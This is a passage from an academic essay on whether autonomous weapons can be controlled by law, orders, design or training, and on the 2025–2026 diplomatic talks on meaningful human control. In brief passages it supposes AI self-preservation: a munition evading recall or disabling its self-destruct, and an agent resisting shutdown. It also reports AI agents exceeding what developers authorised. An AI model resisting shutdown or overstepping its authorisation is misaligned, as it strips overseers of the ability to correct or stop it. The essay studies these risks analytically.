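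Noam Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reaches a similar result from the principal-agent model. He examines three ways to steer an agent, which correspond roughly to ex ante, ongoing and ex post control: incentives, which a principal mainly sets before delegating a task; monitoring while the agent carries it out; and enforcement afterwards. Lawyers and economists developed all three for human beings, and Kolt argues that they have no simple counterparts for AI agents, which do not by default value money or freedom. He is writing about software that shops and books flights, but he supplies much of the reasoning that is missing from the paper on weapons.

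However, premise 1 treats understanding a command and having something to lose as a single requirement, though the case of the loyal sentry showed that they are separate. A machine that understood orders but had nothing to lose would meet only the first.

Premise 2, that a weapon is not such an addressee, has diplomatic support. The GGE on LAWS placed the obligations of IHL on people and states, "not on machines", and wrote in the December draft that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The day before the group adopted its final report, Armenia's delegate welcomed the fact that the revised draft retained human responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). In November the CCW's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews'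 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Even a binding protocol would not by itself make a weapon an addressee, because it would bind the states that joined it.

These statements concern whom the law binds, whereas premise 2 is a factual claim about machines. If a parliament imposed a legal duty on the Harpy, the weapon would still compare radar signals with its library, which has no entry for a prohibition or a court martial. The premise is therefore plainly true of weapons of this sort.

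In premise 3, "selects" means that people's earlier decisions leave several outcomes open and the software uses sensor data to settle which one occurs. It does not imply that the weapon deliberates. This selection is the executive autonomy that Verdiesen and her co-authors allow even a fully autonomous weapon. How much people leave open varies from weapon to weapon. AI may also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, depending on its design and use (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

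For the conclusion to follow, premise 1 must mean that laws, orders and sanctions can affect a weapon only by addressing it, though the "only" is unstated. Even if the conclusion is true, someone could still control the weapon, as a driver controls a car, which can't take orders either.

### Mines and missiles

A landmine cannot understand an order or fear punishment, and it explodes under whoever steps on it, sometimes years after the soldiers who laid it have gone home. A guided missile cannot respond to orders or threats either. Armies have used both for generations without anyone concluding that the theory of power was incomplete, because orders act on the soldier and the soldier acts on the weapon. If an autonomous weapon is a more elaborate tool of the same kind, then Verdiesen and her co-authors have noticed only that tools cannot be threatened.

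An autonomous weapon has no one inside it to take orders, but that alone does not mean that control has been lost. Any argument that goes straight from "it cannot obey" to "nobody controls it" therefore fails.

But governments did see a problem with mines. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and it keeps working when nobody is left to supervise it. States wrote a CCW protocol on mines, and in 1997 many governments went further and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. They dealt with this practical gap by placing duties on people, such as recording and clearing minefields, and did not need a new theory of power to do so.

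The missile is different because the pilot has already chosen which object it will strike. An autonomous weapon leaves more undecided than the missile does. It is more discriminating than a mine, but it can search a large area, while a mine stays where someone put it.

The comparison with tools also tends to hide a difference in what these weapons replace. Guided missiles replaced unguided rockets and shells, to which nobody gave orders. A munition that searches an area for an hour does work that a pilot or a patrol would otherwise do. Those people can read rules of engagement, and in most armies they have a duty to refuse a plainly criminal order. When a commander delegates the search to a machine, he removes from target selection a person who could follow those rules or refuse such an order.

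*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which evaluates a proposal by O'Keefe and his co-authors, quotes their explanation that the law of agency developed on the assumption that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law, whatever their principal wants. This duty prevents principals from profiting at the expense of third parties by having an agent break the law for them. O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that if a machine without this duty replaces a human agent, the public loses that protection.

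Neither a missile nor an autonomous weapon is a person who can be given orders, but only the autonomous weapon has replaced such a person. This seems to be the best explanation of why autonomous weapons raise a question that missiles did not.

### Companies and states

The word "nonhuman" leaves the claim open to a quick rebuttal, since companies respond to fines and licence conditions, and IHL applies primarily to states. If governments can control something as abstract as a limited company, it is odd to suppose that they can control only humans.

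O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the law regulates artificial persons by regulating the human beings through whom they act. When a regulator fines a company, a clerk opens the letter, a lawyer explains it, and directors who want to keep their posts change the procedure. A munition has no staff who could read the letter or worry about the consequences. Verdiesen and her co-authors therefore need a narrower term than "nonhuman", one that covers only things that contain no person able to receive a command.

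A defender of the comparison could go further and treat the munition as part of the military unit that launched it, much as a bank's trading software is part of the bank. The unit understands orders and has much to lose. This is a sensible way to assign duties, and it fits the responsible human chain of command that the experts insist on.

Power over the people in a unit helps control a munition only while someone in the unit can still reach it. A bank that receives a warning from its regulator can switch off its software within minutes. Suppose instead that a unit launches a munition that has no receiver and can search for an hour, and twenty minutes later the unit receives an order to cease fire. Everyone in the unit understands the order and wants to obey it, but they cannot stop the munition during the remaining forty minutes. Adding a better recipient for the order would not solve the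 problem.

### Rules built into the machine

A speed bump slows down a driver who has never read the highway code, even when no police are around. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, made such effects central to his book *Code*, whose second version appeared in 2006. He counted architecture, including how streets are built and software is written, as a regulator alongside law, social norms and markets. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on his insight that designers can make digital artefacts serve regulatory purposes.

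Applied to weapons, this weakens the argument more than the comparisons with mines or companies do, because it denies the unstated "only". Suppose a parliament forbids attacks outside a declared area, and engineers write the boundary into the munition's software, which then rejects every target beyond it. The rule now takes effect each time the munition selects a target during the attack, although the munition understands nothing and has nothing at stake. The rule may hold more firmly than an order would, because working software always applies the boundary, while a frightened conscript can ignore it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum making a similar point, that machines that operate properly are not merely law-abiding but "embodiments of law".

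Weizenbaum's remark needs care, because a munition that strikes a lorry full of pipes may also be operating properly. It embodies the rule that engineers wrote, which may express the legislature's intent well or badly. Limits on area, time or the number of strikes translate well into software, because software can measure them. Proportionality is much harder to translate, because the expected harm and the anticipated advantage may both change when the enemy withdraws or a column of refugees enters the square.

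O'Keefe and his co-authors cite Ashley Deeks, a law professor who wrote in 2020 that programmers of a lethal autonomous system have to encode every applicable rule of the law of armed conflict, since no human will step in between the system's decision and its execution. They also cite other lawyers who doubt that programmers could do this, because applying a law often takes interpretation, for which code is too rigid, and because some laws cannot be reduced to a set of decision rules.

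Design is also an indirect form of power. The statute in the example influences the engineers and the officials who buy the munition, as it would other people, because they have careers to lose. Through them, the legislature affects the weapon before launch, but the result is then fixed. If the front line later shifts, the boundary in the software stays where it was unless someone can send a new one.

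The objection succeeds nonetheless. Law can act on a machine at the moment of selection without addressing it, so the "only" in the argument does not hold for law. The argument's defenders can still say that design implements some legal rules much better than others, and that it implements the rules as they stood when the engineers or the operator last set them.

### Rewards and penalties in training

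Engineers train many modern systems by *reinforcement learning*. They let the system act, score its behaviour numerically, and adjust its internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A negative score makes a kind of behaviour less likely, as a fine is meant to do. If such scores count as sanctions, then sanctions already extend to machines, and can be applied more consistently than an army can apply them to sentries, because every bad act during training can be detected.

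A small calculation shows what such a penalty does. Suppose a targeting system earns 10 points for striking a launcher and loses *F* points for striking anything else, and suppose it has learned to maximise its expected score. Let *p* be the probability, in the system's own estimate, that the object in view is a launcher. It fires when

10*p* − *F*(1 − *p*) > 0, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (10 + *F*).

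With a penalty of 10, the system fires at anything it rates above 0.5. A penalty of 90 raises the threshold to 0.9, and a penalty of 990 raises it to 0.99. So a heavier penalty makes the system more cautious, as it did with the sentry. But the penalty only sets a threshold, which the engineers could have entered directly.

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, two legal scholars whom Kolt quotes, argue that deterrence works on a robot only if someone encodes the penalty in its algorithm. A sanction gives an existing person a new reason to act. A sentry who hears that he will lose a month's pay for sleeping on duty is the same person as before, with one more reason to stay awake. Training instead changes the system's parameters. Once training has ended, the munition need not represent any future penalty, and a munition that destroys itself in the attack will not be there to receive one. Some systems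 could continue to learn in the field, but that is close to what the experts want to prevent when they ask that no weapon significantly modify its own mission parameters. Training by reward is thus better understood as a method of design, in which engineers use feedback to shape the system before launch.

Engineers might go further and try to give a machine a real stake, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An AI agent that cared about its own money would have conflicts of interest with the person it worked for, which the law of agency exists to manage. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. On a battlefield, such a stake would be worse than none, because a munition with an interest in its own survival might evade a recall or disable its self-destruct mechanism.

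He also doubts that incentives address the right fault. People who fail their principals are often disloyal, like a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. AI agents often fail because they are not competent at an unfamiliar task, as when a customer-service system misstates company policy in answer to an unusual question. The pipe lorry is an example of incompetence. If the software puts the probability that the lorry is a launcher at 0.97, the munition will strike it despite a penalty of 90. A penalty of 990 will prevent the strike, but the munition will then also spare every real launcher that it rates below 0.99. To strike the launchers and spare the lorry, it needs better recognition, which no penalty can provide if its sensors cannot tell steel pipes from launch tubes.

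### Systems that can read a rule

Large language models cast doubt on an assumption behind the replies so far, that a machine cannot understand a rule. A user can give such a system a written instruction, and the system can work out how it applies to a new case and adjust its actions. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the leading AI systems can already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, without anyone first translating the laws into the short list of coded rules that many lawyers used to imagine computers would follow.

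They propose that developers build *law-following AI*, meaning agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them. They worry about the alternative, an *AI henchman*, which is a loyal agent that treats the law as just another consideration and breaks it whenever it expects to get away with it. They are unsure which laws an agent should follow, though they give priority to central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power, partly because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from liability afterwards. In such settings, they would require deployers to show that an agent follows the law before anyone may use it.

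To make sense of this, they introduce the idea of a *legal actor*, an entity to which the law attributes actions and assigns duties, whether or not it has any rights. They use the example of a knife to answer the comparison with tools. We should blame the stabber for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They also respond to the objection that machines have no intentions. An intention may largely be a disposition to act in ways that further some end, and a machine can have such a disposition whether or not it has an inner life.

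Duties of this kind would have a practical use. An employer can be held liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee committed one. The Institute for Law & AI argues that an AI agent's behaviour can be truly wrongful in this sense only if the agent had a duty to violate. Courts could instead ask what duty a human would have broken by doing the same thing, but this might obscure real differences between people and machines.

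Applied to weapons, the proposal challenges premise 2, that a weapon cannot be an addressee. A munition running a capable language model might resemble the conscript who has lost his radio more than a missile. After jamming cut its link, it would still carry its rules of engagement, and it might apply "do not attack beside a school in use" to a building that nobody had marked on a map. This would restore, in some form, the addressee that the commander had removed from the point of selection.

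O'Keefe and his co-authors do not claim this much. They limit their proposal to agents that work through a computer and set robotics aside as a separate field in which progress has been slower. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology, which suggests it is still a design goal. An operator cannot give the Harpy or the SPICE-250 a written rule.

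Language models ease the problem that code is too rigid to express legal rules, but they do not improve a weapon's sensors. A munition that could read those rules would still depend on its sensors to establish whether the people in a lorry are civilians.

The rules themselves may also fit autonomous weapons badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that much existing law depends on human-centred concepts, such as intent, that don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems. It adds that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful at a machine's speed or scale. The rule of proportionality has both problems. It depends on what an attacker expects, and it was written for commanders who weigh one attack at a time. A hundred munitions might each make a defensible choice and together leave a town without ambulances.

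AI systems do not always obey. O'Keefe and his co-authors cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025, which refused between 85% and 99% of requests that broke the rules and complied with between 71% and 85% of those that did not. At those rates, a weapon would carry out between 1 and 15 of every 100 unlawful attacks it was ordered to make, and refuse between 15 and 29 of every 100 lawful ones. Answering text requests is a different task from choosing targets, and newer models may well do better, so the figures only illustrate the kind of error to expect. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which AI agents had gone beyond what their developers had authorised, which is evidence that written instruction is not yet a reliable means of control.

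If engineers overcame all this, a law-following weapon could refuse its commander. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, it would have gained some autonomy with respect to the commander over whether to attack, and the legislature would have gained influence at his expense. That is the purpose of the proposal, and the duty to refuse criminal orders has the same effect on a human soldier. But the weapon would then be subject to both laws and political instructions, two kinds of power that Verdiesen and her co-authors list side by side, and these can conflict. An army would have to trust the weapon's reading of the law over that of the officer who launched it. Few armies are likely to accept this while the weapon refuses even one lawful order in twenty.

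The machine would still have nothing to lose, so it could receive commands but could not be threatened, and sanctions would have to fall on people. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept this and present their proposal as a complement to the liability of developers and users.

### What is left of the argument

Premise 1 holds for orders and sanctions if they are treated separately. An order needs an addressee who can understand it, and a sanction needs one who also has something to lose. The premise fails for law in general, because a legislature can have a rule built into a machine that understands nothing. Premise 2 is true of the weapons that armies are known to use, mainly because nothing in them can understand a command, not because they are nonhuman. It could become false of some future weapon, at least for orders. How far Premise 3 holds depends on how much people decide before launch,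 which is nearly everything for a guided missile and a good deal less for a munition that searches a hundred square kilometres.

These changes narrow the conclusion. Once a munition is in the air, a new statute, order or threat has no effect on what it selects unless a person can still reach it or its software can process the message. Otherwise, engineers, commanders and operators influence its selection only through what they built in or set beforehand.

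The gap in the theory is therefore fairly small. Dahl's definition and Leveson's hierarchy already allowed for machines, and Lessig shows how rules can act on them through design. It is harder to close the gap in practice, especially for a weapon with a long search time, a broad class of targets and no working link, where the gap is widest. A commander who wants to narrow it has to change one of those three things before launch.

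## Meaningful human control as a rule for states

A commander who could shorten a munition's search or narrow the area it searches may have no reason to do so unless someone with authority insists. Governments have that authority over their own armies. Since 2013, campaigners and diplomats have debated whether international law should oblige governments to use it, and much of the debate has been about the phrase "meaningful human control".

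### A promise that needed defining

Article 36, a small British group that campaigns on the harm weapons do to civilians, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. (The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.) The British government had told Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this promise meant little until ministers explained what form the control would take, and asked them to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

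The group argued from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. Human involvement can therefore be too slight to count as control, and states would have to define the threshold that "meaningful" marks.

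In 2016 the group Article 36 explained why it preferred "meaningful" to other adjectives. "Appropriate" ties the standard to the context, while "effective" and "sufficient" tie it to an outcome. The group wanted a general principle that also suggested human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. The phrase's vagueness was partly an advantage, because delegations that disagreed about almost everything else could use it at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014.

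Verdiesen and her co-authors trace the adoption of the phrase "meaningful human control" to the shortcomings of traditional notions of control, but its origin only partly supports them. Article 36 wanted a government to accept a duty and explain how it would carry it out, which is a very traditional sort of power-oriented control. The group was not looking for a way to exert power over a machine. It found that there was no standard by which anyone could tell whether the government had kept its promise.

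### What would count as meaningful

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 CNAS primer. Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. They proposed three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

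The first two of these describe a person's state of mind at the moment of decision. Only the last concerns the machine, through the work of engineers and instructors. None of the three requires that anyone be able to recall the weapon.

Horowitz and Scharre also warned against setting the standard too high. If soldiers in past wars had seldom met it, failing to meet it would not distinguish autonomous weapons from earlier ones. An artillery crew firing at coordinates sees neither the target nor the people near it, yet few lawyers conclude that the gun is outside human control.

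They did not settle whether meaningful human control adds anything to the law, and the governments in Geneva still disagree about it. On one view, it adds nothing and is a way of designing and using weapons so that people can comply with IHL. On another, IHL is necessary but insufficient, and human control is a separate requirement that a weapon could fail even if every strike complied with IHL.

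Heather Roff, a political theorist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in a briefing paper for the CCW in April 2016. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. They divided control into three layers: before hostilities, when states develop, review and buy weapons and train people to use them; during hostilities, when commanders plan and carry out attacks; and after hostilities, when institutions investigate and hold people responsible.

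Roff and Moyes's layers resemble Busuioc's ex ante, ongoing and ex post control, but their timing is relative to the war rather than to the conduct of the agent under control. An operator who sets a search area on the third day of a war and then loses contact with the weapon has exercised control during hostilities in Roff and Moyes's sense, but only ex ante control in Busuioc's. A state can therefore exercise control at all three layers and still be unable to influence a weapon in flight.

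Roff and Moyes focused most closely on the word "attack". The duties of proportionality and precaution apply to attacks, so a person must make a legal judgement about each one. In the hypothetical case of the munition over a hundred square kilometres, a commander could treat the whole hour as one attack and make one judgement at the start, although the munition might strike several vehicles in different places. If the munition covered a thousand square kilometres for a week, the same reasoning would let one judgement cover a small campaign. Roff and Moyes argued that unless an attack is limited in space, time and purpose, autonomous weapons will broaden the concept until human judgement has little to do with particular strikes.

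This seems to be the most useful idea in the early literature, because it replaces a vague adjective with quantities that a commander can set. It also exposes a weakness in the second component of Horowitz and Scharre's test. Whether operators have "enough information" depends on whether the action is the launch or each strike, which their three components don't specify.

### The American preference for "judgment"

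The US government had chosen different wording before Article 36 wrote its paper. Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy first issued in November 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept those words when it reissued the directive in January 2023, and Sari still used that version as the American text in his 2026 comparison.

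In a working paper for the GGE in August 2018, the US government explained why it avoided the word "control". An operator might control every function of a weapon but approve each recommended strike by reflex, exercising almost no judgment. Direct control can also make a weapon less likely to do what the commander intends, since a missile that corrects its own course usually lands closer to the intended target than a shell does. And no single level of human involvement could suit every weapon and mission.

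Article 36 had used the same example, an operator who approves strikes by reflex, to show that control must be meaningful. Both sides therefore reject thoughtless approval, and campaigners who accuse Washington of wanting machines to decide alone overstate the difference. The two sides differ on how long the human role lasts. Control suggests that somebody can still change what the weapon does, whereas a commander can complete a judgment before launch. Someone who thinks carefully and then launches a munition with no receiver may satisfy the American formula, but has no control after launch under Leveson's conditions.

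The directive also requires designers to ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. This rule constrains the weapon's behaviour more specifically than the word "judgment" suggests. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defences of ships and bases from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

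The directive is limited as a rule for states because it applies only to the department that issued it, and the department's head can rewrite it without asking Congress or any foreign government.

### How the December draft reaches the machine

The experts in Geneva avoided choosing between judgment and control. The phrase under discussion at a 2025 consultation, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", includes both terms, and its adjective is closer to the American "appropriate" than to "meaningful". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes how the Chair asked delegations whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people could sometimes act more indirectly, before the weapon selects anything.

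The GGE on LAWS kept this phrase in its draft text of 18 December 2025. The group changed the draft several times before adopting its final report in September 2026, so the wording described next is provisional.

Under the draft, nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The draft also prohibits using one if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. States must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply. They may keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but must destroy them once they are no longer needed.

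The draft then lists measures states should use to secure human judgement and control. These involve either changing what people do or having people change what the machine can do.

| Measure in the December draft | What it changes directly | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations | People | "Should", and "must" where the purpose is accountability |
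| Guidance, instructions and training | People | "Should" |
| Legal review of new weapons and of significant modifications | People, who can then reject or alter the weapon | "Should", in addition to existing duties |
| Internal investigation and reporting of incidents | People | "Must" |
| Steps against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily | Mainly people | "Should" |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | The machine | "Should" |
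| No significant change of mission parameters by the system without human intervention | The machine | "Should" |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | The machine | "Should" |
| Operation within a defined perimeter, against military objects only | The machine and those who deploy it | "Should" |
| Understandable interfaces | The machine, to help people | "Should" |

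Every measure, including those implemented in software, is addressed to states. The law affects the weapon indirectly, as it did when a parliament had engineers build a boundary into a munition, but a treaty requires more people to act. For a limit on area, the defence ministry has to include the function in its specification, and legal reviewers can reject a weapon in which it doesn't work. The commander then chooses the boundary for a particular mission, and the operator enters it.

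The treaty's text affects what the munition hits only if every one of these steps is done correctly. If the ministry forgets to specify the function, or the operator types the wrong coordinate, the text has no effect, and the other states that agreed to the rule may never find out.

In the draft, the experts wrote "must" about individual accountability, the suppression of violations and the investigation of incidents, but "should" about limits on targets, time and area, mission parameters and deactivation. The firmest language therefore concerns how a state deals with its people, and the measures that would constrain the machine are recommendations. The draft partly makes up for this by forbidding the use of weapons whose effects the state cannot anticipate and limit. A state that launches a weapon with no limits on area or time will find it hard to show that it could do both.

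The measure on deactivation also requires less than it may appear to. A state can meet it with either the ability to deactivate the weapon in time or a built-in mechanism such as self-destruction. A munition with no receiver that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy it, although its commander could not call off a strike beside a school. The draft limits how long a weapon can operate without practical control, but does not require that anyone be able to stop it during that time.

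In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots addressed the weakness of "should". It asked the experts to delete the words that separate the section on reviews and testing from states' legal obligations, so that the section's measures could become requirements. In *Box V* (2026), the coalition welcomed the statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

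### What changed before September

In den Bosch circulated new versions in June and July, further suggestions in August, and another revision on 3 September, with a day and a half of the mandate left. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records why he removed one paragraph. Austria said the paragraph covered manufacturing and other issues, so it probably came from the December rule against making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

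His explanation shows how hard it is to write a rule for states when they haven't agreed that it is a rule. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, but "should" could suggest that an existing obligation was optional. Because he had no acceptable verb, he removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this.

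The December draft asked states to ensure that the people who use a weapon understand its capabilities, limitations and likely effects. In a smaller revision, In den Bosch changed the aim to making these things understandable, because he thought that understanding itself was difficult to ensure. A state could meet the new standard by providing a manual, even if nobody read it.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. Since the meeting was running late, the Chair had proposed stopping the clock, a diplomatic fiction that keeps a session on its official date. That probably explains why Human Rights Watch dates the end of the talks to the early hours of 5 September. The organisation credits the final text with affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and with restricting systems that cannot comply. It also lists what the group took out:

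- references to design and development;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- international law beyond IHL, as part of the scope;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but other accounts support the general picture. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. These accounts describe the final report without quoting it, so they are better evidence of which subjects were removed than of its exact wording.

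Of the four deletions, that of design and development probably matters most for control of the machine. The December draft had asked states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of the weapons. Much of the indirect route depends on designers, because commanders can set only the limits that engineers have made possible. Legal review still lets states apply the law before fielding. Armenia had welcomed the inclusion of legal review in the text of 3 September, and Turkey referred to it the next day. But a reviewer mostly judges a weapon that others have already designed.

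The group may also have dropped the rule on mission parameters. Hours before the adoption, Turkey said it understood a paragraph on the subject to allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within human-authorised parameters, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. A week later, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the elements missing from the report, along with legal reviews of modified systems. The simplest explanation is that the group dropped the paragraph on the evening of the adoption. If so, the report no longer contains the measure that most directly keeps a weapon's autonomy executive.

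The central phrase may also be changing. The Turkish and American delegates mentioned control before human judgement, and applied "human" only to judgement. But the French and Italian delegates used different wording, and word order is unreliable evidence in automatic transcripts and interpreted speech. According to Italy's delegate, the report recognises that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. That would answer the Chair's 2025 question in favour of control before launch, at least for some weapons.

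### Who decides what control requires

Almost every government now accepts that humans must keep some control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. It saw no convincing case for more restrictions and argued that these weapons could reduce harm that IHL is meant to prevent.

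This position has some merit. A gun that defends a ship in open water and a munition that searches a town need different safeguards, and a detailed rule written for the munition could make the gun unusable. An army also knows its own weapons better than diplomats do.

But if each state chooses what a duty requires, the duty gives states very little influence over what the others do. Dahl's measure applies to governments as well as to students. If a government would have kept a certain level of control anyway, a rule that lets it choose the level doesn't change the probability that it will do so, and *M* is zero. Austria's delegate similarly said that many national interpretations could undermine IHL, and called for legal clarity.

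Turkey accepted the September text on narrower terms. It holds that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It reads "must" in the text as restating duties that each state already has under the treaties that bind it. Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol whose Article 36 requires legal reviews of new weapons, so it does not regard the text's paragraph on such reviews as binding it to the protocol's terms.

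Turkey is right that constant direct control would be a poor general requirement. It would rule out the automatic mode of most existing ship defences, and a weapon would violate it if its radio link were jammed, even if the operator had done nothing wrong. Few supporters of a treaty ask for constant direct control. The objection is weaker against a requirement to limit the area and duration of a weapon's search, because an operator can set those limits before launch.

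The American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. The US had avoided the word "control" for years, so this was either a notable concession or a sign that the surrounding text had made the word acceptable. The US wanted more time to work out how existing IHL applies and when states should review modified weapons. It proposed subgroups of legal and technical specialists and a voluntary exchange of national practice. This position is close to the view that human control is a means of complying with existing law.

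The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for international humanitarian law, believes existing law needs additions. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) argued for keeping the elements in the Chair's draft and adding two rules to any binding instrument. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. The other would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

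The words "by nature" are stricter than the December draft's "military objects". A missile launcher is a military objective by nature. A civilian lorry can become one by use if soldiers load it with ammunition, but a sensor that recognises shapes cannot detect the change. The restriction would limit autonomous weapons to targets whose appearance usually indicates their legal status. People are especially difficult targets for the same reason, because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded gains protection from attack but looks much as he did before. The rule would not protect the lorry full of pipes, but a commander could no longer lawfully set the munition to attack lorries.

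Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit systems that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict others. Diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and regulations the two-tier approach. It has wide support, and France found it in the September report. The dispute is over where to draw the line between the tiers and whether crossing it would break a new law.

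### The November conference

Support for binding rules grew during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them members of the CCW. By September, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76, including 70 CCW members. Those 70 are about 55% of the convention's 128 members, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

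Before the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They argued in a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), that the September report already supplied the elements for one. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

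They did not succeed. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that its Swiss president told reporters some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate. The instrument's legal form is still open, and Anews quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as insisting that a binding instrument remains possible. In September, Turkey had objected to treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

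The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It noted that, the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Accounts agree that Russia helped prevent a stronger result but differ about which other states did. RTS named the United States as a second opponent of binding rules. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relays *The Guardian* in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* ("Killer robots are already here"), reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans had looked for a compromise. It also lists France, Germany and Britain among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. This seems to conflict with its statement that European states supported or were open to a new protocol, and with France's willingness in September to accept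 a mandate to negotiate. The list is secondhand and may simplify positions that were more conditional.

If consensus fails again in 2028, supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A conference outside the CCW could adopt a treaty by majority vote. South Africa and India have both warned against parallel processes. The treaty could contain firm limits on targets, area and time, but it would bind only the governments that joined. In other countries, defence ministries would have no treaty duty to write those limits into specifications, and engineers would have none to build them.

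## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Governments that specify limits on a weapon's targets, area and time of operation still need a way to tell whether the weapon is under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, propose one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start with the conditions under which people control their own actions, and extend them to actions that people carry out through machines. Their theory does not require power over nonhuman systems. Santoni de Sio later co-wrote the paper with Verdiesen and Dignum about the missing account of such power.

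### Guidance control

They extend a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is *compatibilist*, meaning that people can be responsible for what they do even if their genes, brains and circumstances caused them to do it. Compatibilists don't think responsibility requires some uniquely human power to escape causes, so they need not accept that handing a decision to a machine ends human responsibility for it.

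On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person has *guidance control* over an action if the mechanism that leads to it is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is moderately responsive if the person, faced with strong reasons to act differently, would recognise them and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.

An agoraphobic man may see someone lying hurt in the street and know that he ought to help, but stay indoors because his phobia makes it extremely hard to act on that reason. He lacks responsiveness. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons quite well, but does not own the mechanism behind those responses, because somebody else installed it. To own a mechanism, people must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for those effects, and they must base both beliefs on evidence. A woman who settles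 an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition, and she cannot blame the coin because she chose to rely on it.

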